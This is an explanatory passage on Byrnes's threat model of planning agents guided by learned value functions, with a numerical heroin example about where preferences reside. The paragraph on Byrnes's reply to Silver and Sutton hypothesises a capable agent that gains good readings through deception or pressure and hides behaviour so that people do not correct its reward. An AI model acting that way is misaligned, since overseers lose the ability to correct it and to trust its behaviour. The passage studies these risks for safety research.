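The participants here differ over what goal the planner receives. The first imagines an agent that gives its planner a particular result to achieve, such as a route to a shop or a way to get diamonds, while the second imagines a planner that looks for anything with a high value score. MuZero and TD-MPC2 work in the second way, because their engineers wrote the search to maximise an estimated return. An agent that chose its own subgoals could work in the first way, but something in it would still have to decide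 which subgoals are worth pursuing, and an error in that decision could also lead to counterfeit money.

### Byrnes's threat model

Byrnes's own main concern is a system in which planning and a learned value function work together all the time. In outline, it works as follows:

1. A world model, trained to predict what will happen next, predicts the consequences of a possible plan.
2. A value function, which plays the part of the critic, judges how good those consequences are.
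3. The system pursues plans that the value function rates highly and drops the others.
4. Rewards arrive, and temporal-difference learning updates the value function.

The planner pursues whatever the value function rates highly at that moment, so the central danger is a mismatch between the value function and the designers' intended goal. This can happen because the reward fails to capture that goal, or because the value function learns something other than the reward, as the CoinRun critic did when it responded to the wall instead of the coin. A better world model leaves the mismatch in place and helps the planner find more effective ways to reach the wrong goal.

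Byrnes conjectures that the human brain works roughly like this, though he expects some psychologists to reject the claim. He also thinks a competent general AI would have to choose plans in a similar way. Systems such as TD-MPC2 show that the basic mechanism can produce serious errors in simulated robots. The threat model applies less directly to a language model trained with GRPO, which has no learned critic and no built-in planner. The threat model's importance therefore depends partly on which designs developers choose in future.

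In 2025 Byrnes used this argument in a reply to David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers. Silver and Sutton had predicted that AI agents would increasingly learn from their own experience, with rewards based on measurable results in the world. An agent asked to improve someone's fitness, for example, might receive a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. They suggested that user feedback could adjust the reward function, so that people could correct a badly chosen reward before it did much harm.

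Byrnes replied that this leaves the technical problem of alignment unsolved. An agent that plans well and values good readings or favourable feedback has a reason to obtain them by deception or pressure if that works better than helping. Gradual correction works while the agent's mistakes are visible and the agent doesn't resist being corrected. A more capable agent might foresee that some behaviour would lead people to change its reward function, and hide that behaviour. This part of the argument is a prediction about future systems. It also assumes that the agent comes to value the readings or the feedback, which Turner says designers shouldn't take for granted.

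### Where a system's preferences lie

Byrnes's model locates a system's preferences in its value function. The alternative is that preferences belong to the whole system, including its habits, beliefs and the plans it happens to consider. One test case is a person who has never taken heroin and does not want to, despite knowing that it would be intensely pleasurable.

This shows that expecting a reward is different from wanting it. Byrnes, who discusses cocaine and other addictive drugs, argues that the person refuses because they predict that taking the drug would make them care about little else. That prospect is unattractive by their present values. Because they never take the drug, its reward never changes those values.

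In a simple model, a person's value function assigns 8 to the expected pleasure of heroin and −13 to the expected addiction, for a total of −5. An evening at home scores 2, so the person stays in. If someone forces the person to take heroin once and the reward is 20, an update with a step size of 0.5 raises the drug's value from −5 to 7.5. The person now prefers heroin to staying at home, so changing the value function has changed the preference, as Byrnes's view predicts.

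The person's choice also depends on the other parts of the system. If their world model didn't predict addiction, the same value function would give heroin a score of 8 and they would take it. If they never thought of taking heroin, they would stay at home whatever score it would have received. Neither the value function nor the choice can therefore be inferred from the other alone.

A defender of Byrnes's view can reply that the world model holds beliefs, and that a false belief about addiction is not a new preference. This reply works well for a system with separate parts for prediction and evaluation, but less well for an agent whose habits also influence which plans it considers. The participant in *Do the Safety Properties of Powerful AI Systems Need to Be Adversarially Robust?* who shares Turner's view argues that the whole agent does the optimising. On this account, the value function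 forecasts reward, and the agent may use that forecast as one piece of information.

If a PPO actor running without its critic has preferences at all, they must be in the actor's weights, because the critic plays no part in its choices. In TD-MPC2, the critic's scores help to decide every action, though the predicted rewards and the available plans also matter. This difference affects what engineers should repair, because correcting the critic can change TD-MPC2's next action but won't change a deployed PPO actor's behaviour until someone retrains the actor.
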